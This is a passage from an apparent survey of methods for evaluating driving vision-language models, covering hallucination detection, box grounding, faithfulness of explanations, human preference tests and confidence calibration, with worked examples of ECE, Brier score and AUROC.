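Giving the judge more evidence helps. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, asked three small VLMs to write ten descriptions each of 300 street scenes. They split the descriptions into sentences and asked GPT-4o whether each sentence contained anything false, giving it the image and the dataset's own labels for the objects, their positions and the weather. Checking each sentence separately shows an engineer which ones are wrong, and the labels keep the judge from relying only on its own reading of the image. But labels for cars and pedestrians don't show whether a car braked because of one of them.

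Long and colleagues used these verdicts to test a method that needs neither a reference nor labels. The method converts each description of a scene into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the patterns that account for 95% of the variation among that scene's descriptions, and rebuilds each list from those patterns alone. The distance between the original and rebuilt lists is the description's hallucination score, and the method selects the description with the lowest score. It picked a description free of hallucinations 87% of the time, which Long and colleagues report as a 19% improvement over not selecting.

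The method relies on accurate descriptions resembling each other and false ones standing out. If all three models mistake a parked van for a moving one, the mistake becomes part of the consensus. If only one description mentions a cyclist half hidden behind the van, that description may be mistaken for a hallucination. To provoke more errors, Long and colleagues used small models and shrank the images, so their results are weak evidence of how often a current model hallucinates.

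### Checking what the explanation points to

If a model draws a box around the object it is describing, an evaluator can compare the box with one that a person drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 if the boxes are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Many evaluations count a box as correct when the IoU is at least 0.5.

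This rule is much stricter for small objects. Suppose the model's box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the left. For a nearby lorry 200 pixels wide, the boxes share 190 pixels of width and together cover 210, so the IoU is 0.90. For a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide, they share 10 and cover 30, so the IoU is 0.33 and the box counts as wrong.

Small objects are also harder to find. In *UniDrive*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe the main hazard in a two-second clip and draw a box around it. The model uses several low-resolution frames to follow movement and one high-resolution frame for detail. Its average IoU was 83.7% for large objects and 31.0% for small ones. Video-LLAMA, an older video model, scored 67.9% and 6.9%. An average over all objects would hide how poorly both models locate small ones, such as a distant child.

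Text scores can't replace this check. When Gao and colleagues removed UniDrive's ability to output boxes, its average IoU fell from 61.2 to zero, but its BLEU score fell only from 60.3 to 60.1. The descriptions had hardly changed, so a reader couldn't have told from them that the model could no longer mark the car it was describing.

The text and the boxes can also contradict each other. *Answer with Evidence* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images from roadside cameras. A model might answer that one vehicle is waiting but draw boxes around two. Most evaluations score the answer and the boxes separately, so neither score reflects the contradiction.

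Guan and colleagues assembled 34,736 questions with answers and linked each answer to the bounding boxes that support it. For answers that contain a number, they measured how often that number equals the number of boxes, which they call consistency. After ordinary training, Qwen3-VL-8B's consistency was only 26.6%. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the order of the output, because a model that answers first gives a number before it has located anything. They trained a second version to draw the boxes first, then improved it further by rewarding it for finding objects that appeared in several of its own attempts.

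| | Answer first | Boxes first | Boxes first, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore of the text | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Number matches boxes | 26.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| Box quality (F1) | 52.2 | 73.0 | 75.6 |
| Answer and boxes both correct | 46.3% | 51.2% | 55.5% |

F1 combines the share of the model's boxes that are correct with the share of the real objects that it boxed. The text score barely differed between the models, although the second model's answers matched its boxes more than three times as often.

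Consistency is easy to raise without improving accuracy, however. Guan and colleagues took the first model's output and replaced every number with the count of its boxes. This raised consistency to 99.9% but lowered the share of correct numbers from 42.7% to 14.1%, because the model had often counted correctly and then boxed too few objects. A model that boxes only three of eight cars and answers "three" is also perfectly consistent. This is a realistic concern because the boxes-first model found 77% of the objects when there was only one, but 34.8% when there were seven or more.

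A model can also draw an accurate box around the wrong object. In one of UniDrive's failures, a pedestrian was walking in the car's own lane, and the reference advice was to brake and yield. UniDrive instead boxed a large parked vehicle and advised moving slightly to pass it. In another failure, it boxed a pedestrian on the pavement rather than a car that had stopped at the roadside and narrowed the way ahead. The first error is clearly dangerous, while the second is more debatable because a careful driver might watch both the pedestrian and the car. An evaluation with one reference box per scene treats the two errors alike. Gao and colleagues suggest that future datasets should mark and rank several hazards.

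### Changing the reason to see if the decision changes

Even a true explanation with a perfect bounding box may not be faithful to what caused the model's decision. To test whether a car slowed because of a merging cyclist, an evaluator can remove the cyclist from the images, keep everything else the same, and run the model again.

| | The car still slows | The car no longer slows |
|---|---|---|
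| The model still mentions the cyclist | It is giving a reason that isn't in the scene | It is giving a reason that isn't in the scene |
| The model no longer mentions the cyclist | The car did not need the cyclist as a reason to slow | This is what we would expect from a faithful explanation |

The bottom-left result needs careful interpretation. If the cyclist and a red light further on were each enough to make the car slow down, removing only one would not change what the car does, even though both were reasons. The evaluator would also have to remove the light alone, and then both.

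Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, ran a related test in which they changed the written instructions and facts. In the scenario, an automated car is stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road, where a double solid line makes overtaking illegal. The opposite lane is empty, and in an earlier study most experts on automated vehicles recommended overtaking anyway. Three versions of GPT-4.1 received a simulated image and facts such as speeds and distances, then chose whether to overtake or stay behind.

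At first the models received no guidance on what to consider, and all three stayed behind the cyclist in every run. Suryana and colleagues then gave the models a list of 13 considerations, including safety, legality, efficiency and comfort, and told them that avoiding physical harm comes first. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model chose to overtake.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
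|---|---|---|---|
| No considerations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Considerations | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Considerations, reasoning step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Considerations, comparing both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Next they took GPT-4.1 with the last set of instructions and added an oncoming car. They varied how soon it would arrive, whether another car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following the cyclist, and whether the explanation had to be short. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times and fitted a statistical model to the results. In the reference case, where the oncoming car was 1.7 seconds away, the estimated chance of overtaking was 12.4%. It rose to 74.3% when the oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away, and to 34.9% when a car was waiting behind. Both increases make sense, at least as descriptions of how people drive. But a passenger in a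 hurry lowered the chance to 5.6%, and the time spent behind the cyclist had no clear effect.

Asking for a short explanation lowered the chance of overtaking to 0.2%. In an earlier trial with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 overtook in 28 of 30 runs with no length limit, and in none when it was limited to a few sentences. Because the length of the explanation changed what the car would do, an evaluator should test a model at the length its users will get. The long answers took almost 20 seconds to generate, which is far too slow for deciding whether to overtake.

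Suryana and colleagues write in their discussion that they do not claim a causal relationship between reasons and decisions. They are too cautious on one point. The considerations did cause the model to overtake, because the researchers changed nothing else when they added them. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model's explanations report that cause. All 360 explanations they checked mentioned that crossing the line was illegal. The model crossed the line in some of those runs and stayed behind in others, so the mention of the law doesn't show what determined the decision. A stricter test would check whether the explanation mentions the hurried passenger in cases where adding the passenger changed the outcome.

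The test also covers only one situation, and the researchers chose the instructions because they led to the decision the experts preferred. In the second stage, they changed the text but not the image, so this stage shows that GPT-4.1 responds to a sentence about an approaching car, but not whether it would respond to the car itself.

Models that write out their reasoning before planning a path raise the same problem, because the text can match the path without influencing it. Suryana and colleagues point out that Alpamayo-R1, a 2025 NVIDIA model, learned to reason from explanations that people wrote after watching driving videos. Such training can teach a model to produce convincing explanations without making its decisions depend on them.

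An evaluator can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its planned path by editing the reasoning. For example, the evaluator can replace "yield to the pedestrian" with "the road is clear", leave the images unchanged, and have the model plan the path again. If the path stays the same, the text had little influence on it. A changed path shows that the reasoning matters, but this may be undesirable, because a model whose path closely follows its text will also follow it when the text is wrong.

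Kenny and colleagues' CW-Net explains the motion planner through concepts rather than free text. This makes faithfulness easier to test, because an engineer can check whether the planner's behaviour changes with a particular concept instead of interpreting a paragraph. However, the system can only give reasons that its developers included as concepts.

### Asking people which explanation they prefer

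Gao and colleagues also asked 25 licensed drivers to compare UniDrive's explanations with those of Video-LLAMA. Each driver looked at 30 difficult scenes, with the two explanations side by side in random order, and chose the better one on three criteria.

| | UniDrive | Video-LLAMA | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More useful for a safe decision | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Describes the scene more accurately | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
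| Would trust more in their own car | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

These margins are large, and people can notice things that no automatic score covers, such as an explanation that is true but irrelevant. But the drivers were choosing between two models, and the better of two explanations can still be dangerously wrong. UniDrive would have won just as clearly if its explanations were mediocre and Video-LLAMA's were terrible. Including explanations written by people would have shown how far UniDrive's fall short of them.

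The table also suggests that trust depends on more than accuracy. UniDrive's win rate was 5.2 percentage points higher on trust than on accuracy, so in at least 5.2% of the comparisons, a driver trusted UniDrive more without finding it more accurate. Those explanations may have been more useful, or they may just have sounded more confident. If confidence was the reason, training a model to win such votes would teach it to sound confident.

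People can also miss errors in text that reads well. Gao and colleagues identify the hazard in one example scene as a white hatchback, then credit UniDrive with correctly identifying a white van.

The drivers were between 20 and 32 years old and answered advertisements on a campus, so older drivers might choose differently. The 750 votes on each criterion came from only 25 people looking at the same 30 scenes, so the percentages are less certain than the number of votes suggests. The participants also compared the texts while not driving, and a long, detailed explanation may win when people have time to read it but be useless to a driver with two seconds to brake.

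### What each method can miss

Suppose a car slows for a red light while a cyclist merges ahead of it. An annotator watching the recording thinks the car slowed for the cyclist, and the model gives the same reason and draws an accurate box around the cyclist. This explanation would get full marks for word overlap and grounding. A judge would probably accept it, and most people would like it. Only a test that removes the cyclist could reveal that the explanation names the wrong cause. Faithfulness isn't enough either, as with the doctored 35 mph sign.

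| Method | What it can detect | A bad explanation that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Unfamiliar wording, missing phrases | One that copies the reference but gets the colour of the light wrong |
| Language-model judge | Contradictions with the reference or labels | A plausible plan from a model that received no picture |
| Grounding | A box on the wrong object, or a number that doesn't match the boxes | One that points to a real cyclist who had no effect on the decision |
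| Faithfulness test | A stated reason that makes no difference to the decision | An honest account of a decision that rests on a misread sign |
| Human preference | Text that is confusing or beside the point | A confident error that is better written than the alternative |

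## Does a model's confidence match how often it is right?

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a low confidence score, because the operator then has a reason to check it. For operators to rely on these scores, they have to match how often the model is right (calibration) and tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination). Both depend on how the developer obtains the scores, since different methods can give very different scores for the same answer.

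### How developers obtain a confidence score

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), the model receives the question again with its own answer and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead uses ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Stated confidence works with any model that accepts text, and a driver can understand it. But a model generates its rating like any other text, so the rating may not match the probabilities behind its answer. Some models rarely give a number. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tried three prompts on SmolVLM, a small open model, and got a readable figure in only one of five attempts.

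Developers with access to a model's token probabilities can compute internal confidence from them. Suppose a model answers "The crossing is clear", and the probabilities of the four words are 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.60. Their mean, the measure that Ferdous uses, is 0.88. Their product, the probability of the whole sentence, is 0.55. The mean is high because it averages "clear", the word that matters to the driver, with three words that are easier to predict. The product may understate the model's confidence that the crossing is clear, because some probability may have gone to "empty", which would have meant the same thing.

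A third method is to run the model several times and see how often its answers agree. In *Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) combine this with stated confidence. They give a language model the same written description of a traffic scene several times, and each time it chooses an action. They then ask it how likely each choice is to be correct. The probability of an action is the sum of the confidences for that action divided by the sum of all the confidences. For example, if three runs choose "slow down" with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two choose "keep going" with 0.6 and 0.5, the probability of slowing down is 2.4/3.5, or 69%, compared with 60% if each run counted equally.

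Repeated runs take too long for many driving decisions, so Yao and colleagues use their results to train a smaller model that predicts the probabilities directly. The answers from repeated runs can also agree because they share the same mistake.

A model can be confident by any of these measures without using the image. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of pictures, one matching common knowledge and one contradicting it. In driving, a contradictory picture would be one of a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Four common confidence measures, including stated confidence, were much worse at detecting errors on the contradictory pictures than on the matching ones.

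VAUQ, their alternative, measures whether the model becomes less certain when it loses the relevant part of the image. It uses entropy (*H*), which is zero when one word has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more words. The method computes the entropy of the answer, removes the image patches that received the most attention while the model was writing it, and computes the entropy again:

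VAUQ = *H*(full image) − α × [*H*(patches removed) − *H*(full image)]

A high score suggests that the answer is wrong, and α sets how much the image counts. Suppose α is 2 and a model answers that a light is green with a probability of 0.9, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If removing the lamp from the image lowers the probability to 0.6, the entropy rises to 0.67 and the score is 0.33 − 2 × 0.35 ≈ −0.37. If the probability stays at 0.9 without the lamp, the score is 0.33. VAUQ therefore treats the second answer as less reliable, even though the model was equally confident in both cases when it saw the full image. The method assumes that attention identifies the relevant patches. If the model attended to the wrong lamp, removing that lamp could still raise the entropy and make the answer look well supported.

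### Three measures of confidence

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, and weights each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

The *Brier score* does not need groups. It compares each confidence *c* with the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and takes the mean over all *N* answers:

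Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Lower is better for both. *AUROC*, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

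Suppose a model answers 100 questions about traffic lights. It gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 40 at 0.6, and 24 of them are right. The group at 0.9 is right 75% of the time and the group at 0.6 is right 60% of the time, so:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

Brier score = (45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.222

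For AUROC, there are 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which makes 2,139 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two are tied in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059:

AUROC = (720 + 529.5) / 2,139 ≈ 0.58

The table compares this model with two others that give the same 100 answers with different confidence.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
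| 0.9 or 0.6, as above | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| Always 0.69 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 when right, 0.1 when wrong | 0.58 | 0.445 | 1.00 |

The model that always gives 0.69 is perfectly calibrated on average, because 69 of its 100 answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The model in the last row has by far the worst ECE and Brier score. An engineer who knew how its confidence behaved could still find every mistake, but a driver who took the figures at face value would ignore the model.

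The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so the score alone can't show which of them is poor. Here, the model that always gives a confidence of 0.69 has a slightly better Brier score than the original model, although only the original's confidence helps to find errors.

ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.81, of which 71 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.89, of which 99 are right. Each set is off by 10 percentage points. If the evaluator puts all answers between 0.8 and 0.9 into one group, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, use ten groups, while Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, sort the answers by confidence and divide them into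 groups of equal size. ECE figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

### Five models on driving questions

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report all three measures for five models of up to 10 billion parameters. Two of the models were built for driving: DriveFusionQA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. The questions came from four datasets:

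- DrivingVQA has multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests.
- NuScenes-QA-mini asks about objects, their number and what they are doing. Another language model, GPT-4, marked the answers.
- STRIDE-QA Bench tests spatial reasoning. An answer counts as right if the distance is within 25% of the true value and the heading is within 10 degrees.
- Open Spatial Reasoning has only 50 questions, about the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

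Mammen and colleagues used about 1,000 questions from each of the first three datasets. They asked each question with the clean image and with four versions in which software had added fog, motion blur, a patch of glare, or blurred spots like dirt on a lens.

The table shows the results on DrivingVQA with clean images. All figures are multiplied by 100, so an AUROC of 50 is chance.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
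|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 21.5 | 29.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 | 21.9 | 30.2 | 51.3 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 | 13.5 | 27.2 | 49.0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 45.5 | 24.0 | 30.8 | 56.6 |

DriveFusionQA had the lowest ECE, but its AUROC was at chance, much like the model that always gives a confidence of 0.69. Alpamayo 1.5 had the lowest accuracy and the worst calibration but the best discrimination. Even so, its AUROC of 56.6 would be of little use to a driver.

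Damaging the images changed no model's accuracy on this dataset by more than 2.2 percentage points in any condition. The models may have been robust to the damage, or they may have answered many of the questions from general knowledge of driving, as in DriveBench. Testing the models with no image would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Mammen and colleagues did not do so.

On NuScenes-QA-mini, where the answers depend more on what is visible, image damage had a larger effect. Glare was the most harmful type for three of the five models. Each cell gives the result with clean images, then with glare.

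| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 47.5 → 60.0 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 51.7 → 60.1 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 30.6 → 40.6 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 27.2 → 28.5 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 29.4 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

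These figures also show roughly how confident the models were. If a model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For Qwen3.5 this gives about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare. Its accuracy fell by almost a third with glare but its confidence did not fall, so an operator looking only at the confidence would not have known that anything was wrong with the camera image.

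DriveFusionQA's accuracy and ECE both improved slightly with glare, but its AUROC fell from 61.6 to 54.9. An evaluator who reported only accuracy and ECE would have concluded that glare did no harm.

The AUROC and the ECE may describe different confidence signals, which affects how much we can learn from these results. Mammen and colleagues computed AUROC from VAUQ scores, which can be negative and so cannot be used directly as probabilities in an ECE. They do not specify where the confidence for the ECE and Brier score came from. DriveFusionQA may therefore have one signal that is fairly well calibrated and another that does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The first signal might separate them better than the table suggests, and computing AUROC from the same confidence as the ECE would show whether it does.

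The choice of VAUQ could also make the models look worse than they are. In Park and colleagues' tests on general questions about images, VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 model-dataset combinations, with scores from 64 to 89. On DrivingVQA, its AUROC ranged from 49 to 57 across all conditions. The driving questions may be harder to judge, or VAUQ may suit them poorly. A comparison with plain token probabilities on the same questions would show which.

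A program that gives 50% confidence to every answer always has a Brier score of 25, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are both 0.25. All 25 Brier scores on DrivingVQA were worse than this, ranging from 26.5 to 31.8. This comparison assumes that Mammen and colleagues used the version of the score given above, which considers only whether the chosen answer was right, and not the version that adds up the errors over all the answer options. The figures fit this assumption. For example, a constant confidence of 92% with Qwen3.5's accuracy on clean NuScenes-QA-mini images would score about 49, close to the reported 47.5.

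Across all four datasets, only DriveFusionQA on STRIDE-QA Bench had a Brier score below 25. It scored 18.1 with clean images, but only 8.9% of its answers were right, and giving every answer 8.9% confidence would have produced a better score of 8.1. Evaluators should therefore compare a model's Brier score with accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score it would get by always giving a confidence equal to its accuracy.

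STRIDE-QA Bench was the hardest dataset, with accuracies between 6.9% and 19.9%. LLaVA-OneVision's AUROC there was between 34 and 41, well below chance, so its wrong answers tended to have better VAUQ scores than its right ones. Mammen and colleagues acknowledge that the results on Open Spatial Reasoning are too noisy to interpret. For example, Qwen3.5's apparent improvement from 42% to 50% with glare was a difference of four questions.

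Mammen and colleagues also tried Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses the model's attention to emphasise the relevant parts of the image before the model answers. On DrivingVQA with clean images, it raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points but worsened its ECE, Brier score and AUROC. DriveFusionQA gained only 1.3 points of accuracy, but its confidence generally became more reliable. Developers therefore have to recheck how reliable a model's confidence is after making the model more accurate.

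### Asking the model whether it is sure

Researchers were already questioning driving models about their confidence in 2024. Xing, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOTRUST*, asked six models questions about driving scenes, followed by "Are you sure you accurately answered the question?" They counted how often each model was right and sure, or wrong and unsure:

Uncertainty-based accuracy = (right and sure + wrong and unsure) / all questions

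Overconfidence ratio = (wrong and sure) / all questions

DriveLM-Challenge, the baseline model from a 2024 competition, had an accuracy of only 35.5% but the highest uncertainty-based accuracy, 71.2%. It scored this high mostly because it often expressed uncertainty, and the metric gives credit for wrong answers that are uncertain. A model with the same accuracy that was uncertain about every answer would have scored 64.5%. A model that is certain about every answer gets a score equal to its accuracy. LLaVA-v1.6 fit this pattern almost exactly, with an accuracy of 54.1% and an uncertainty-based accuracy of 54.2%. Any model that is wrong more than half the time would therefore score higher if it always expressed uncertainty than if it always expressed certainty.

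DriveLM-Challenge's answers to the follow-up question were still of some use. The percentages imply that it expressed confidence in about 9% of its answers, and that about 86% of those were right. But it also expressed doubt about more than three-quarters of its right answers, so a driver who discarded every doubted answer would have had few left. Reporting how often its confident answers were right and how often it doubted right answers would have been more informative than combining the two into one score.

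The overconfidence ratio has a similar problem, since it is low for a model that is never sure. LLaVA-v1.6 had the highest ratio, 45.5%, and was sure of nearly every wrong answer. Xing and colleagues attribute this result to GPT-4o-mini in their text, but their table gives that model a ratio of 28.0%.

A yes-or-no answer also can't show whether a model is 60% or 95% confident, so researchers later asked models to give their confidence as a number. Xuan and colleagues did so in 2025 with general questions about images and video. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions from many academic subjects, GPT-4.1 was right 65% of the time and had an ECE of 0.32. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image during its reasoning, was right 74% of the time and had an ECE of 0.05. Its ECE was higher on other tests, reaching 0.24 on a set of mathematics problems. The other models were mostly overconfident.

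Xuan and colleagues also gave the models the same problems as pictures and as text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ECE was 0.43 with pictures and 0.20 with text, and most of the other models also did worse with pictures. A driving model tested on text questions may therefore seem better calibrated than it is with camera images. However, all of these models are now old, and o3's results show that large calibration errors are not inevitable.

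### When stated and internal confidence disagree

A model's token probabilities can help indicate whether its answer is right even when its stated confidence does not. Ferdous compared the two using 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels. He damaged the photographs in six ways at three levels of severity. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, whatever its accuracy. The table gives the AUROC of its stated confidence and its token probabilities in five conditions.

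| Photographs | Wrong answers (approx.) | Stated confidence | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The AUROC of 0.92 for clean photographs is based on one wrong answer, and it means only that this answer had lower internal confidence than about 92% of the right ones. Ferdous's confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.97 is misleadingly narrow because he calculated it by resampling the same answers, which cannot show how a different mistake would have scored. The conditions with 7 to 13 errors are better evidence, and they mostly support his claim that internal confidence is the more useful signal.

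The exception is severe low light, where accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while both kinds of confidence fell by less than 0.06. Internal confidence was no better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. SmolVLM's internal confidence was also barely better than chance in low light, with an AUROC of 0.54. This matters for driving because a driver is most likely to need help at night or in a dark tunnel.

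The tests used small models and photographs of food, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a large driving model. Ferdous also used only one prompt per model to ask for confidence, and its wording may partly explain why Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence hardly varied. But he cites earlier work by Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025), who tested three commercial models, including GPT-4 Vision. The models were overconfident throughout, and their calibration errors grew as the images were damaged more.

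Internal confidence can also be high when the image has little influence on the answer. For each model and benchmark, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* examined the fifth of answers that were least sensitive to the image. The share of these that were wrong but had above-median internal confidence was 25% to 30% for most models on HallusionBench, a test designed to provoke hallucinations, and 5% to 15% on POPE, which asks whether objects are present. A threshold based only on token probabilities would let many of these wrong answers through.

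### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

Developers can train a model to state better-calibrated confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give two confidence figures, one for its perception of the image and one for its reasoning. It combines them using the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average is. Confidence of 0.4 for perception and 0.9 for reasoning gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.65. In driving, separate figures could help an engineer tell a misread sign from a misapplied rule.

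Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested this method on ten benchmarks, mostly of mathematics questions with images. For the 8-billion-parameter version, training led to large improvements on the usual measures, reducing the average ECE from 0.402 to 0.081 and raising the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.77.

Yang and colleagues then prevented the model from using its written reasoning when it stated its confidence. If the confidence depended on the reasoning, hiding the reasoning should have lowered it. Confidence fell by an average of 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1 before training, but rose by 0.018 after training. In a separate test of the 4-billion-parameter version, the trained model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its responses, but its confidence did not consistently fall after them.

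One explanation is that the model learned which kinds of question are difficult. For example, it might give low confidence to questions about distant pedestrians and high confidence to questions about nearby traffic lights. This would improve both ECE and AUROC, but the model's confidence would stay high even when it misread a nearby light, because it would depend on the kind of question rather than on the model's reasoning.

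The confidence may still be useful. The AUROC of 0.77 is an improvement, and the model could use the image and the question while its reasoning was hidden, just as a person might correctly judge that a photograph is too dark without reading anyone's reasoning about it. But the result rules out treating the confidence as a check on the accompanying explanation. If a model explains that "the cyclist is turning left" and adds "90% confident", the figure may have little to do with whether that explanation is sound.

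A model's confidence in the same reasoning can also change with the surrounding text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave language models identical partial solutions in different contexts and asked for their confidence. On average, the models reported lower confidence in the baseline setting than in the others. These were text models, but a driving assistant's context also changes, for example after a long conversation about the route.

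Other results suggest that stated confidence is fairly stable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reworded the prompts for four sets of text questions. Stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded, and 0.913 when the request for confidence was reworded. Small models were less stable. But stability alone is not evidence of quality, since a model that always states 90% would be perfectly stable.

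When wording does affect confidence, averaging the scores from several wordings can help. Zollo and Zemel gave simulated robots several versions of the same instruction, such as "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug", and averaged the resulting confidence scores, which consistently reduced calibration error. The robot still carried out the original instruction. Each added version requires more computation, but the versions can run in parallel.

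### Correcting confidence, and what happens when the weather changes

A developer can also correct a model's confidence without retraining the model. This is called recalibration. The developer collects answers on held-out data, meaning data that played no part in training, and compares the confidence with the outcomes. A simple function then converts each original confidence into a corrected one. In Platt scaling, a common method, the function is:

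corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × confidence + *b*))

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. In the example with 100 answers, the best values are about 2.31 and −0.98. They change a confidence of 0.9 to 0.75 and leave 0.6 unchanged, which matches how often the answers in each group were right. On those answers, the ECE falls from 0.09 to zero and the Brier score falls from 0.222 to 0.209, which is better than the 0.214 for always giving 0.69. The developer would need a separate set of answers to find out whether the correction works on new questions.

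The AUROC stays at 0.58 because the correction doesn't change which answers have higher confidence. Recalibration can bring the confidence figures closer to the model's actual accuracy, but it cannot help an operator rank the answers by reliability. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, the best correction only changes that shared value.

A single confidence correction may also be wrong for some kinds of output. Zollo and Zemel found that their simulated robots were overconfident about some parts of a movement and underconfident about others, so they fitted a separate correction for each part. An evaluator of a driving model could fit separate corrections for traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs if there are enough examples of each.

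Changing conditions are a bigger problem, because the correction assumes that the relationship between confidence and accuracy stays the same. Ferdous tested this with temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence by changing the odds it implies. This temperature is separate from the one that controls how a model picks its words. On clean photographs, his model was right 99% of the time, but its confidence was only about 0.90. The best setting squared the odds, raising a confidence of 0.90 (9 to 1) to 0.99 (81 to 1). This reduced the ECE on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002.

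He then applied the same correction, which had been almost perfect in good light, to the damaged photographs. It helped in most conditions, where accuracy was still high. In severe low light, where only 22% of the answers were right, it made the model more overconfident, raising its confidence from about 0.87 to about 0.98 and the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

Recalibrating a model on clean images sometimes improves its calibration in bad conditions too. The results from Mammen and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5's confidence was about 50 percentage points too high on clean NuScenes-QA-mini images and 63 points too high in glare. Because the model was overconfident in both conditions, subtracting 50 points would reduce the error in glare to about 13 points. But the operator would still see confidence of around 43% for answers that were right less than 30% of the time.

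Developers could collect held-out data at night, in fog and in glare, and fit a correction for each condition. The system would then have to identify the condition before choosing a correction, and it would have none for conditions nobody had anticipated. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, instead of relying on a confidence threshold afterwards. Such a check could catch a frame that is too dark, but not a sharp, well-lit frame in which a lorry hides the crossing.

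## Does the model decline to answer when it has not seen enough?

A low confidence score helps an operator only if it changes what the operator receives, either because the system shows the score or because the model abstains. A model has reason to abstain on a driving question when it does not know the answer, or when the cameras did not record what anyone would need to answer it. A model can be good at recognising one of these situations and bad at recognising the other.

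### Coverage, selective risk and the threshold

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a model answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers:

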